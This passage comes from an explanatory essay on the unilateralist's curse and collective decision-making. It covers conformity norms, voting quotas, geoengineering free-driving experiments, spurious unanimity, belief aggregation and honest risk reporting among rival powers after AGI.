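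The principle concerns how often actors go ahead alone, but doesn't specify how they choose when to do so. In the running example, good and bad actions are equally common and each power favours half of all proposals. If each power goes ahead only when its estimate is above about 1.2, it acts on 22% of proposals. The group then takes 6.7% of bad actions and misses 6.7% of good ones, so it is no longer biased towards acting or not acting. But the powers would also comply if each acted on a random 31% of the proposals it favoured. This would remove the bias too, but the group would get about 22% of proposals wrong.

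### Three routes and three norms

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply with the principle. Actors can share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. If they can't talk, each can lower its estimate to allow for the others' restraint. Or they can keep their own estimates and let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues call this last option moral deference and suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

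Moral deference is useful because people often still disagree after a thorough briefing, and because few can do the calculations that the second route requires. It also protects the independence that makes a vote worth holding, because a power that changes its mind merely to fit in after losing a vote will add less information with its next one.

One norm for putting moral deference into practice is to follow existing laws and customs that would lift the curse if everyone followed them. Where no suitable institution exists, actors can create a procedure, as American biologists did when they paused recombinant DNA research in 1974. Another norm is to press for a majority vote and obey the result.

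Both norms require communication. For actors who can't communicate, Bostrom and colleagues suggest a third norm, under which an actor goes ahead only if they judge that most of those able to take the action would vote for it.

These norms do not depend on a particular moral theory. A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, could treat them as genuine moral rules. Others could treat them as practical aids to serving the common good.

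### The imagined vote

The third norm achieves nothing if an actor knows only its own estimate. Suppose a power in the running example has a positive estimate. The action is then probably good, so the other powers probably have positive estimates too, and the power will expect a majority in favour. If its estimate is negative, it will expect a majority against. The imagined vote always matches the power's own opinion, so the risk of wrongful action stays at 57.8%.

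To do better, a power needs separate evidence of what the others think, such as their public statements or past votes. Even then, it may overestimate how many of them agree with it. Suppose each power knows how the others would vote, except that it sometimes mistakes a power that disagrees with it for one that agrees.

| Chance of mistaking an opponent for a supporter | Wrongful action (V = −1) |
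|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 25% | 25.8% |
| 50% | 45.2% |
| 100% | 57.8% |

The risk rises quickly because one optimist's mistake is enough for the action to happen. Pessimists make the opposite mistake, but they can't stop anyone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm to help somewhat even when predictions are poor, as long as the most optimistic actors realise they are unusually optimistic.

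An actor that knows it tends to overestimate agreement could require a larger expected majority before acting. If each actor mistakes a quarter of its opponents for supporters, but acts only when it expects at least four approvals out of five, the group takes 8.9% of bad actions and misses 4.9% of good ones.

### Ellsberg and other mavericks

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that revealed how hopeless the military situation was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret.

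Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that progress has often come from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and that following the principle of conformity throughout history might not have made things better overall.

Bostrom and colleagues reply, in part, that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. Their own examples include a much less famous disclosure by the *Progressive* magazine. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the magazine's staff pieced together the mechanism and published it. They thought that weakening nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

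A record of mostly successful mavericks would also be compatible with the curse. In the running example, 63% of the actions that the five powers take are good, even though nothing counteracts the curse. A fairer test is what share of the good actions a better procedure would have prevented. A majority vote would have prevented only 3.1% of them.

In the model, someone who is truly alone is nearly always wrong. If one power favours an action and the other four oppose it, the odds are 149 to 1 that the action is bad. So if lone dissenters have often been right, their opponents were probably not independent judges trying to serve the common good. Ellsberg's colleagues had careers to protect, and some had presumably helped to run the war, so their silence was weak evidence about the public interest.

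Another reply is to imagine a wider electorate, since many outsiders might have voted to leak the Pentagon Papers. But an actor who can choose an imaginary electorate can usually find one that agrees. Outsiders also hadn't read the papers, so Ellsberg would have had to guess what they would think after reading them.

### When a majority has one source

The principle can also mislead an actor who counts opinions without checking where they came from. Suppose three of the five powers approve an action because of a single shared assessment, while the other two object after each making their own. The action wins the vote 3–2, but only one assessment is in favour and two are against. If all three are equally reliable, the odds are 5.3 to 1 that the action is bad.

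The case against a lone dissenter weakens in the same way. If the powers copy half their judgements from a common source, the odds against the dissenter fall from 149 to 1 to 6.7 to 1. If the four opponents all repeat one assessment and the dissenter has an equally good assessment of its own, the odds are even.

This argument supports weighing sources as well as votes. It does not justify the dissenter in going ahead, since even odds are hardly a good reason to take an irreversible step. Weighing sources could matter more if powers rely on AI advisers. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI agents assigned different personas often drift back towards the underlying model's view. A panel of such advisers could appear to disagree while reflecting one source.

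### Dissent as a source of evidence

A dissenter who complies in action can also deprive the group of evidence, because sometimes the only way to learn whether something works is to try it. The voting models leave out this drawback.

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, simulated groups of ten scientists choosing between two treatments. Treatment A worked 50% of the time and B worked 55% of the time, but the scientists didn't know this. In each round, they tried the treatment they preferred, shared the results with their neighbours in a network and updated their beliefs. They also wanted to do what their neighbours did, so each valued treatment A at

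k × (a − b) + the success rate it expected from A

where a and b are the numbers of neighbours who last used A and B, and k is the strength of the wish to conform. They valued B in the same way, with a and b swapped.

Groups settled on the better treatment 96% of the time when k was 0.0005, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when k was 0.1. At the higher value, three neighbours using A can keep a scientist from trying B, even if the scientist believes that B always works and A works half the time. Some simulated scientists used the worse treatment despite knowing which was better.

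Weatherall and O'Connor give a historical parallel. In the early 1700s, the physician Charles Maitland oversaw the variolation of Lady Mary Wortley Montagu's son in Turkey. Variolation meant putting pus from a smallpox infection into a small scratch, which usually caused a mild illness and then immunity. Maitland knew it worked but hesitated to perform it in front of his colleagues in England. The practice spread among the nobility only after Princess Caroline had two of her daughters variolated.

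Conformity does better when nobody can gather new evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor discuss a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which each person receives one piece of information and then adopts the majority view of their neighbours. Conforming often makes people more accurate, for the same reason that taking a majority vote does.

The objection to conformity is therefore strongest for small, reversible experiments. Releasing a gene drive would also produce evidence, but perhaps too late to use it. A group could encourage its members to run contained trials and still require a vote before a release.

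Much useful dissent in science requires no irreversible action. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) gives the example of research on the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which nearly disappeared, but a few dissenters kept it alive and it led to a treatment. They were defying the majority in thought, as the slogan recommends. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) recounts a related argument that people often see the failures of an accepted theory only when they compare it with an incompatible rival.

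It may be hard to keep thinking independently under pressure to conform, though. Galindo-Silva (2026), in *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, models a group whose members can recognise a failed routine only if they question routines in ordinary times. For example, a member of an investment committee might ask a sponsor to justify a proposal. Colleagues can't tell whether the question comes from diligence or hostility. They assume diligence when many people ask such questions, but when few do, the questioner looks like an opponent, so even fewer people keep asking.

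In this model, a group can reach a point where hardly anyone still has an independent judgement to suppress. Protecting dissenters from punishment lets those who still have one express it, but this helps at first only if they are competent enough. The habit of judging independently takes longer to rebuild, because members reconsider it only occasionally. Galindo-Silva's argument is theoretical, but it suggests that groups following the principle should openly reward questions before a decision while discouraging anyone from acting alone afterwards.

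### Where institutions already do the work

Armstrong accepts the argument for the principle but doubts that people need it everywhere, because many institutions already make good use of overoptimistic individuals. His example is drug testing. Suppose five laboratories could each forward a harmful drug, with the same errors as the five powers. If later tests stop 19 in 20 harmful drugs, the chance that the drug reaches patients falls from 57.8% to 2.9%, about the same as with a majority vote.

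Armstrong also uses entrepreneurs as an example. Most people may think a new business idea is worthless, and they are usually right. The curse gives founders good reason to be cautious, since each will probably fail. But society still benefits when many of them try, partly because founders and investors bear most of the losses themselves.

The principle matters more where such protections are weak. Armstrong's example of a small risk of extreme harm is research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics objected, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, as was the practice in ordinary research. Estimates of the likelihood of extreme disasters also differ more, because such disasters are rare and the estimates rest more on models than on data. Doubling the errors in the running example would raise the risk of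 wrongful action from 57.8% to 84.2%.

Poor regulation can have the same effect. Armstrong notes that governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect and control pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol should have taken far more care. He thinks company size matters with new technologies, because a small company's mistakes are easier to correct. A large technology company could quickly spread a popular product that harms many people, for instance by automating an entire profession, and governments might then be unable to remove it.

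One case from virology involved both a new technology and a small risk of extreme harm. In 2016 Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus, hoping it would lead to a better smallpox vaccine. Despite widespread concern that the same technique could bring back smallpox, they published their findings in 2018 (UnHerd, 2020). Later stages of testing could not make the published method secret again.

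### When the curse outweighs existing caution

In their most important reply to the historical objection, Bostrom and colleagues argue that other pressures may already have discouraged people from acting alone. If scholars of past centuries deferred too much to authority, the curse could have moved them closer to the right amount of independent action. Bostrom and colleagues still think the initial case for the principle is good, and that it is decisive wherever the curse is stronger than the existing bias against acting alone.

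The same reasoning supports a much harsher criticism. Loyalty, fear of punishment and the threat of losing funding or promotion still discourage people from acting alone. If these pressures are usually too strong, the curse is mostly beneficial, and a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

To see how much existing caution is enough, suppose that fear of blame already stops each of the five powers in the running example from acting unless its estimate exceeds a certain level.

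| Estimate needed before acting | Wrongful action (V = −1) | Wrongful inaction (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 29.2% | 0.3% |
| 1.14 | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 42.2% |
| 2.28 | 0.3% | 59.0% |

If fear of blame has already raised each power's requirement by 1.14, the powers are as cautious as the principle recommends. If they then learned about the curse and each raised its requirement by another 1.14, they would miss 59% of good actions. The number of powers matters as much as their attitudes, because a requirement that is right for five is too low for twenty, which would still take a bad action 27.8% of the time.

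*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 participants, that measured the two opposing tendencies. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. People often imposed a risky event when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also avoided being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more cautious. The first tendency was usually stronger, so they acted too often. The fear of responsibility reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

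In one of the games, one of two boxes held a prize. The group opened the first box unless any member insisted on the second. Each member had a private hint and knew how reliable it was. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a simulation for a Santa Fe Institute course, approximates the results. With a $1 prize, the average member of a group of three insisted on the second box only if a hint pointing to it was at least 80% reliable. In a group of fifty, the threshold would be 81%.

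The equilibrium requirement is about 74% for three members, 82% for five and 97% for fifty. In this approximation, people were slightly too cautious in a group of three, about right in a group of five and far too bold in a group of fifty. If all fifty used a requirement of 81%, they would wrongly open the second box about 83% of the time, compared with 6% at equilibrium. These figures come from a student's rough fit to the data and ignore large differences between individuals, but they support the finding that people barely adjust to group size.

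A few post-AGI powers facing an obviously momentous decision might therefore need the principle of conformity less than fifty laboratories would. But this depends on whether they fear blame, and a government or company that answers to nobody may fear blame less than a participant in an experiment does.

AI-run organisations might have different biases. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested conformed to other participants' answers, mainly when those answers were close to the model's own. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five. Adopting someone else's answer differs from holding back from a risky action, but a system that ignores the number of other actors would also set the wrong threshold for acting.

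### Advocacy for digital minds

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the principle to organisations that want to prevent mistreatment of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration. In its main example, AI companies announce a design that makes their systems more likely to deserve such consideration. Ten organisations must each decide whether to start a national political debate about the issue now or wait until the science is further along. Each has a 90% chance of judging correctly. Nine correctly decide to wait, but the tenth starts the debate.

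The chance that at least one of the ten makes this mistake is 65%. The essay argues that real organisations of this kind would largely meet the conditions for the curse. They share the goal of preventing suffering, no authority controls them, and any one of them could provoke a lasting backlash. Even if it took two organisations to start a political movement, the chance of a premature start would be 26%.

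Unlike in Bostrom and colleagues' model, the result in the real situation would depend on who acted. Organisations with poor judgement are more likely to act when they shouldn't, and they may also carry out the plan badly. People also tend to overrate their own ideas, which makes the problem worse.

The essay treats the principle as a reason to lean towards waiting longer than one's own judgement suggests. It also recommends asking why nobody else has acted and having other organisations look for flaws in a plan. If such checks cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, the chance of avoiding the mistake rises from about 35% to 74%.

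Bargaining could help too. Suppose one organisation wants a popular movement and another wants a lobbying campaign, and each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own. If both prefer patient technical work to pursuing both plans at once, they can agree to do that instead.

A vote would do much better than the checks if the organisations' errors were independent. If six of the ten had to approve, they would start the debate too early only about once in 7,000 cases. The risk would be higher in a small field where everyone reads the same research. The essay admits that waiting could also be a mistake, because good policies might arrive after widespread mistreatment had begun. If early action were right, the same vote would approve it 99.8% of the time, while a general habit of waiting would delay it.

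## Disagreement over values and disagreement over estimates

The procedures so far assume that the actors want the same outcome and disagree only because some of them have misjudged how to reach it. Rival powers, however, may want different outcomes. Sharing all information would remove a disagreement over estimates but not one over values. Pooling judgements helps with disagreement over estimates because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the parties have different aims, a vote measures how many of them want the action, not whether it is right.

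The same five opinions can come from differing values or from differing estimates. Suppose every power knows exactly what an action would do. The action is worth −1 to a typical power, but its worth varies between powers with a standard deviation of 1. At least one of the five will favour it 57.8% of the time, as in the running example, even though nobody has made a mistake. Pointing out that the other four have held back won't change that power's mind, because it already knows that they dislike the action.

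Majority voting can also fail when everyone is fully informed. An action that benefits three powers by 1 each and harms the other two by 3 each will win by three votes to two, although it does more harm than good overall. Condorcet's theorem does not help here, since a larger group with the same mix of interests would make the same choice.

### Would the disagreement survive shared information?

The obvious way to tell whether people disagree over values or over estimates is to give them all the same evidence and see whether they still disagree. Aumann's theorem supports this test, because two agents with the same priors whose probabilities are common knowledge can disagree about what to do only if their values differ.

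Powers that can't share everything can still run a rough version of the test in two parts. Each power forecasts specific consequences of the action, such as changes in rainfall or deaths from heat, and separately states how much it cares about each one. If their forecasts match but they disagree about whether to act, the dispute is about values.

Different priors make the test harder to apply. Two powers may read the same reports on a new technology and still disagree about how dangerous it is. This counts as a disagreement over estimates because enough further evidence would usually lead them to agree. But if the action is irreversible, that evidence may arrive only after someone has acted. Until then, neither can persuade the other, just as if they had different values.

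Shared information can also overturn an agreement. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) describes two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. One ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Someone who draws a white ball will think it 90% likely that the two of them have drawn an odd number of white balls, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say "odd", anyone who hears both answers, including the two of them, can work out that both drew white and the number is even.

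### Weitzman's free driver

Economists usually worry that countries will do too little about climate change, because cutting emissions is expensive and each country has a reason to free-ride on the others' cuts. Cooling the planet with reflective particles has the opposite problem. It might cost only about $8 billion a year, so the country that wants the most cooling could impose it on everyone. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls that country the free driver.

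In his model, each nation has an ideal level of cooling, x, and everyone experiences the same actual level, y. A citizen's loss depends on how far the actual level is from the ideal:

loss = λ × (y − x) if y is above x

loss = (1 − λ) × (x − y) if y is below x

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much worse too much cooling is than too little. If λ is 3/4, each unit of excess does three times as much harm as each unit of shortfall. Cooling is free and nobody can undo it, so if nations act alone, the level rises to the highest level that any nation considers ideal.

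Weitzman proposes a vote with an asymmetric quota. Raising the level requires approval from at least a share λ of voters, and lowering it requires approval from at least 1 − λ. He proves that the levels that no such vote would change are exactly those that minimize total loss.

To see why, let F be the share of people whose ideal is at or below the current level. A small increase costs each of them λ per unit and saves everyone else 1 − λ per unit. The average loss per person therefore changes, for each unit of increase, by

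λ × F − (1 − λ) × (1 − F) = F − (1 − λ)

This is negative, so the increase is worth making, whenever F is less than 1 − λ. That happens exactly when more than a share λ of the voters want more cooling, so the vote passes exactly those increases that reduce the total loss.

In this example, five nations have equal populations and ideals of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10. The table gives their total loss, counting one citizen from each.

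| Level | How it comes about | Total loss if λ = 1/2 | Total loss if λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody acts | 11.5 | 5.75 |
| 2 | Three-quarters rule | 7.5 | 4.25 |
| 4 | Simple majority | 6.5 | 5.75 |
| 10 | Each nation can act alone | 13.5 | 20.25 |

Under the three-quarters rule, a proposal to raise the level from 1 to 2 wins four votes out of five and passes. A proposal to raise it from 2 to 3 wins only three votes and fails. Only one nation wants to lower it from 2 to 1, which is less than the quarter needed, so the level stays at 2. If excess is three times as bad as shortfall, 2 is the best level, and free driving is far worse than a complete ban.

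The three-quarters rule resembles the quotas for estimate disagreement, but it has a different justification. When voters share a goal, an extra voter with independent evidence makes the group's verdict more reliable. The decision depends on the margin of approvals over objections, so the share required for approval falls towards one half as the group grows. In Weitzman's model, voters have different wishes and an extra voter is one more person who gains or loses, so the required share stays at three quarters whatever the group's size. A group therefore needs to know which kind of disagreement it has before it chooses a quota.

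Weitzman suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, a 3/4 majority for geoengineering. He imagines a world assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive to carry out its decisions and penalise violations, and a court to settle disputes. He calls the proposal naive and admits that its assumptions are very strong. He assumes that losses grow linearly and that each unit of excess or shortfall harms everyone equally, so people differ only in their ideal levels.

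If that fails, the vote can give the wrong result because it doesn't account for how much each voter cares. Suppose the nation with an ideal of 10 faces flooding and loses ten times as much as the others from each unit of shortfall. With λ at 3/4, the level with the lowest total loss rises to 6, but the vote still yields 2.

The model also leaves out why a free driver would agree to vote. In the example with equal losses, the nation that wants 10 loses nothing if it acts alone but loses 2 under the three-quarters rule. Weitzman writes that he does "not have a good answer" to why countries would accept such a limit on their sovereignty.

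### Free driving in experiments and climate models

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested the free-driver prediction on students in Bologna. Each pair of students acted as a country, and six pairs made up a world. Two pairs had an ideal world total of 2 units, two had 6 and two had 10. In each of fifteen rounds, every pair received 150 tokens and could produce up to 15 units at 4 tokens each. Each pair then lost 10 tokens for every unit by which the world's total differed from that pair's ideal. The instructions never mentioned climate change.

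Everyone knew everyone else's ideal and how the payoffs worked, so the disagreement did not come from missing information. The best total was 6, but the average was 9.8, and the pairs that wanted 10 accounted for 86% of production. The combined payoff was 82% of the optimum, close to the theoretical prediction of 87%.

The 82% figure makes free driving look less harmful than it was, because most of the payoff came from the tokens that pairs received at the start of each round. Pairs would have earned 75% of the optimum even if nobody had produced anything, so free driving gave them only about a quarter of the possible gain from producing the right amount. The pairs that wanted 10 earned 65% more than those that wanted 2.

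In other sessions, pairs could also undo one another's production. Theory predicted an expensive tug-of-war that would still end at the best total, 6, with a payoff of 67% of the optimum. The average total was almost exactly 6, but the combined payoff was only 34% of the optimum, less than half of what the pairs would have earned by doing nothing.

The waste from producing and undoing was smaller than predicted. Most of the damage came from large swings in the total, which was zero or below in about 23% of cases and 15 or above in about 16%. Abatayo and colleagues think many pairs avoided extreme moves to prevent escalation, which made it hard to guess what others would do. These swings did much less harm when only two pairs played.

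In *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in Wyoming with individuals in groups of three. Their groups also produced too much, averaging 10.01 when the best total was again 6. But the members who wanted 10 produced only 6.40 on average and let the others' contributions make up the rest. When only the largest single contribution counted, as in a unilateralist situation, these members raised their production to 9.11, and much of what the others produced was wasted. As in the earlier experiment, the option to undo production did great harm.

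Climate models suggest that free driving could be even more extreme outside the laboratory. *Quantifying Non-cooperative Climate Engineering* (Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) divided the world into thirteen regions and compared full cooperation with each region pursuing its own interest. In the model, the world used eight times as much sulphur for cooling without cooperation, 19.1 million tonnes instead of 2.4 million. India and the developing countries of Asia, which expect severe damage from warming, used most of it.

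The world then warmed by only 1.1°C by 2100, compared with 2.4°C under cooperation, but it was poorer. Without cooperation, the availability of geoengineering raised the combined cost of climate damage and policy from 2.8% to 3.2% of economic output. This result depends on the assumed side effects of the particles, which are highly uncertain.

Full cooperation may not be necessary. In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues modelled 155 countries and examined coalitions of at most four that included at least one of the United States, China, India and Brazil. In their preliminary results from 1,833 scenarios, small coalitions that included countries of the Global South could come close to the best outcome for the world, especially if the average latitude of their populations was just north of the equator. Which countries join may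 therefore matter more than how many, though the researchers have yet to work out which coalitions would be stable.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Unanimous approval by five powers is very strong evidence that an action is good if they share a goal and make independent errors. It may be no evidence at all if they approve for contradictory reasons, a case Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

Mongin's example is a small, traditional country that could build a bridge to a richer, rapidly modernising neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life swept away, and expect the bridge to do this by bringing in a flood of foreign goods. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing it. Everyone favours the bridge, but they can't all be right about what it will do. Mongin argues that their agreement therefore gives an outside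 funder no reason to build it.

The algebra is short. Suppose two people compare acts a and b. Act a leads to outcome c if some event happens and to outcome d otherwise, while act b does the reverse. If someone gives the event a probability p and values the outcomes at u(c) and u(d), their expected gain from choosing a over b is

(2p − 1) × (u(c) − u(d))

One person thinks the event is more likely than not and prefers c, so both factors are positive. The other thinks it is less likely than not and prefers d, so both factors are negative. The product is positive for each person, so both choose a despite disagreeing about the probability and the values. If shared evidence led them to the same probability, one person's first factor would change sign and they would no longer agree, unless that probability were exactly one half.

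*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example, in which two men can fight a duel or call it off. Each values winning at +1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so each prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. If each is 90% sure of victory, both expect to gain 0.4 and both vote to fight, so even a consensus rule, the most cautious quota available, would approve the duel. But one will win and the other will die, so together they lose 4 whoever wins.

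Post-AGI powers could make the same mistake. If two of them each believed its own military AI was ahead, both might vote to end a treaty that restrained them. If they shared their evidence, at least one of them would want to keep the treaty.

Spurious unanimity can also block a good action, even between parties with the same beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians share a set of beliefs, meaning a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. For illustration, suppose two powers agree only that the first has between a 30% and a 70% chance of coming out ahead in a joint project. Coming out ahead is worth +1, falling behind −1, and the project brings each of them a further 0.2. If each cautiously uses the probability worst for itself, each expects to lose 0.2 and refuses. Yet their combined gain would be 0.4 at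 any probability in the range.

### Combining beliefs and values separately

A group might try to avoid these problems by separately combining its members' forecasts into one forecast and their values into one set of values, and then choosing the action with the best expected result. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that this procedure can conflict with the members' unanimous preferences.

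Suppose a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. Suppose also that the group holds any belief that all its members share, and that it never chooses an option when every member prefers the same alternative (the Pareto principle). The only way to combine beliefs that satisfies all four assumptions is dictatorial, meaning the group adopts one member's beliefs and ignores everyone else's.

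Averaging the two duelists' beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning. Averaging their values makes either man's victory worth −2, compared with 0 for no duel. The group should therefore call the duel off, but doing so would violate the Pareto principle because both men want to fight.

Gilboa and colleagues respond by weakening the Pareto principle so that the group has to respect unanimity only when all members agree on the probabilities involved. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's beliefs and values are each a weighted combination of its members'. The group can then pool beliefs and values separately, but it has to be willing to overrule a unanimous vote that rests on contradictory forecasts.

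Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that if a group is also to update its beliefs correctly on new evidence, it must average values in the ordinary way but beliefs geometrically. Suppose one power puts the chance of success at 90% and another at 50%, or odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. The ordinary average is 70%. The geometric average of the odds, which is the square root of their product, is 3 to 1, or 75%. If both powers then see evidence that doubles the odds, ordinary averaging gives 82.4% when done before the evidence and 80.7% when done after. Geometric averaging gives odds of 6 to 1, or 85.7%, in both cases.

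More flexible ways of representing beliefs don't remove the conflict. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a broader class of preferences and concludes that it is still difficult to respect every unanimous preference without ignoring some individuals.

Overruling a unanimous vote would be very hard for rival powers, since no one would be left to enforce the reversal. It would be more practical to ask each power for its forecast before it votes. If all five approve but their forecasts contradict one another, they should treat the approval as provisional until they have compared their evidence.

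### Would values converge after AGI?

AGI could remove some of the danger by making forecasts much better. Suppose an action is worth −1 to a typical power, and opinions have a standard deviation of 1, as in the running example. Suppose also that differences in values and errors in estimation contribute equally to the variance in opinion. If perfect forecasting removed all the errors, the chance that at least one of the five powers favours the action would fall only from 57.8% to 33.6%. With twenty powers, it would still be 81%.

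Whether the rest would disappear depends on whether values converge. Many disputes that seem to be about values are really about facts, which is one reason for optimism. As Gilboa and colleagues put it, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them. AI advisers could also help people find mistakes in their moral reasoning. Great wealth might satisfy most selfish wants and leave people freer to act on their ideals. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, all this might lead the powers towards the same goals.

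On the other side, people may agree today mainly because they need the same things, such as food, energy and security, whatever their ultimate aims. Once those needs are easy to meet, deeper differences could emerge over how to use the remaining resources. People who reflect carefully from different starting points may reach different conclusions, and someone who accepts a moral truth may still not care enough to act on it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse weigh such arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will converge on the right values and be motivated to act on them, and they put more hope in trade between people whose values differ.

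The case against relying on convergence is stronger when any power can act alone, because convergence would have to be nearly complete. If four of the five nations in the example came to want a level of 2 and the fifth still wanted 10, the level would be 10. AGI may also create more free drivers by making large projects, such as cooling the planet or mining the asteroids, affordable to powers that once lacked the money for them.

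Better forecasts could make some good agreements harder to reach. The imagined deal between the United States and China to divide future resources depends on neither country knowing who would win. Once reliable forecasts identify the likely winner, that country has much less reason to sign. Powers with different values may therefore do best to agree early on how to share the gains, and leave disputes about the facts until forecasts have improved.

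### Bargaining and compensation

When values differ, the parties can still look for a deal that each prefers to no deal. Suppose two powers are dividing the nearby and distant parts of space, and each has ten points to assign according to what it values. The first gives the nearby part nine points and the distant part one, because it wants to protect its surroundings. The second gives the nearby part two and the distant part eight, because it wants as much material as possible. If they split both parts equally, each gets five points. If each takes the part it prefers, the first gets nine points and the second gets eight.

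When one power has to give something up, the others can compensate it. In the five-nation example, moving from free driving to the three-quarters rule leaves the free driver worse off by 2 and the other four better off by a total of 18. If transfers of money or resources are worth about as much to the recipient as to the givers, the four could compensate the free driver several times over and still gain.

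Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested such payments in the Bologna game. A pair could offer another pair tokens to produce a certain amount, and the tokens were transferred automatically if that pair complied. With six pairs, reducing the total from 10 to 6 would have saved the four pairs with lower ideals 160 tokens, while 64 tokens would have been enough to compensate the two pairs that wanted 10.

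Even so, unrestricted offers barely helped. The average total fell from 9.8 to 9.5, and the combined payoff rose by about 3%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Many offers were too low or asked for too much, and some pairs ignored offers that would have benefited them. Each paying pair stood to gain only 40 tokens, so at least two had to contribute, and each had a reason to let the others pay.

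A more structured negotiation worked better. The pairs that wanted 10 could only receive offers, while everyone else chose from a short list of amounts and requests. The two recipients had to comply together and share the payment. The average total fell to 8.2 and the combined payoff rose by about 8%. Ghidoni and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the shorter list of possible offers. But payments occurred only 28% of the time among six pairs, compared with 48% when two pairs bargained.

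The pairs could not talk to one another, so governments with months to negotiate might do better. AI negotiators might also find good offers more quickly. But the software enforced every deal, an advantage that powers without a common authority would lack.

The starting point of the negotiations determines who pays. If each power is free to act alone, the others have to pay the free driver to hold back, but if they have already agreed on a ban, those who want the action have to pay for permission. In the five-nation example, moving from 0 to 2 leaves the most reluctant nation 0.5 worse off and the other four 0.5 better off each, so they could easily compensate it. Both negotiations could end at the same level, but free drivers will prefer to start without a ban and reluctant nations with one.

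Compensation can also reward threats. If powers pay one another to abandon harmful projects, each has a reason to start such projects or pretend to want them. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard threats as a serious danger to a future built on trade, because a power willing to create what others hate can demand a lot for holding back. The powers could refuse to pay for any plan that appeared only after payments became available, but they would still have to judge whether a power really wanted its project or was bluffing.

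## Getting honest risk estimates from rivals

Powers that want the same outcome have little reason to lie to one another about a risky action, but rivals have several. A power that wants the action taken can overstate its value. One that is falling behind can exaggerate the danger of a rival's project to slow it down. A power with secret evidence may report less confidence than it has, because an unusually confident estimate would show that it knows something the others don't.

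Suppose five powers estimate an action's value at −2, −1, −1, 0 and +1.5, and have agreed to act if the average is positive. The average of their honest estimates is −0.5, so they hold back. If the most optimistic power reports +5 instead, the average rises to +0.2 and the group acts. The median stays at −1 however much that power exaggerates.

If every power exaggerates, averaging loses its advantage over voting. Suppose reports must lie between −5 and +5. Powers in favour will report +5 and those against will report −5, so the average is positive only when a majority is in favour. In the running example, the error rate rises from 1.3% back to 3.1%.

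### Why the median resists exaggeration

The median works especially well when the powers are choosing a level of something. If the five nations that want 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 units of cooling adopt the average of their reports, honest reports give 4.6, but the nation that wants 10 can report 37 and get 10. If they adopt the median, the level is 4 and reporting 37 changes nothing. That nation can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which would lower it. Any rule that picks a fixed rank, including Weitzman's three-quarters rule, resists exaggeration for the same reason.

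This works only if each nation has a single preferred level, likes a level less the further it is from that one, and would not change its preference after learning what the others know. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu (2023), in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers*, show how fragile the last condition is. In their example, two parties, each with a private signal between −1 and 1, choose between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one. To each party, the risky option is worth its own signal plus β times the other's. If β is 0, each party cares only about its own signal, and if β is 1, both want the same thing. In either case, each party does best by being honest if the rule is to take the risky option only when both prefer it.

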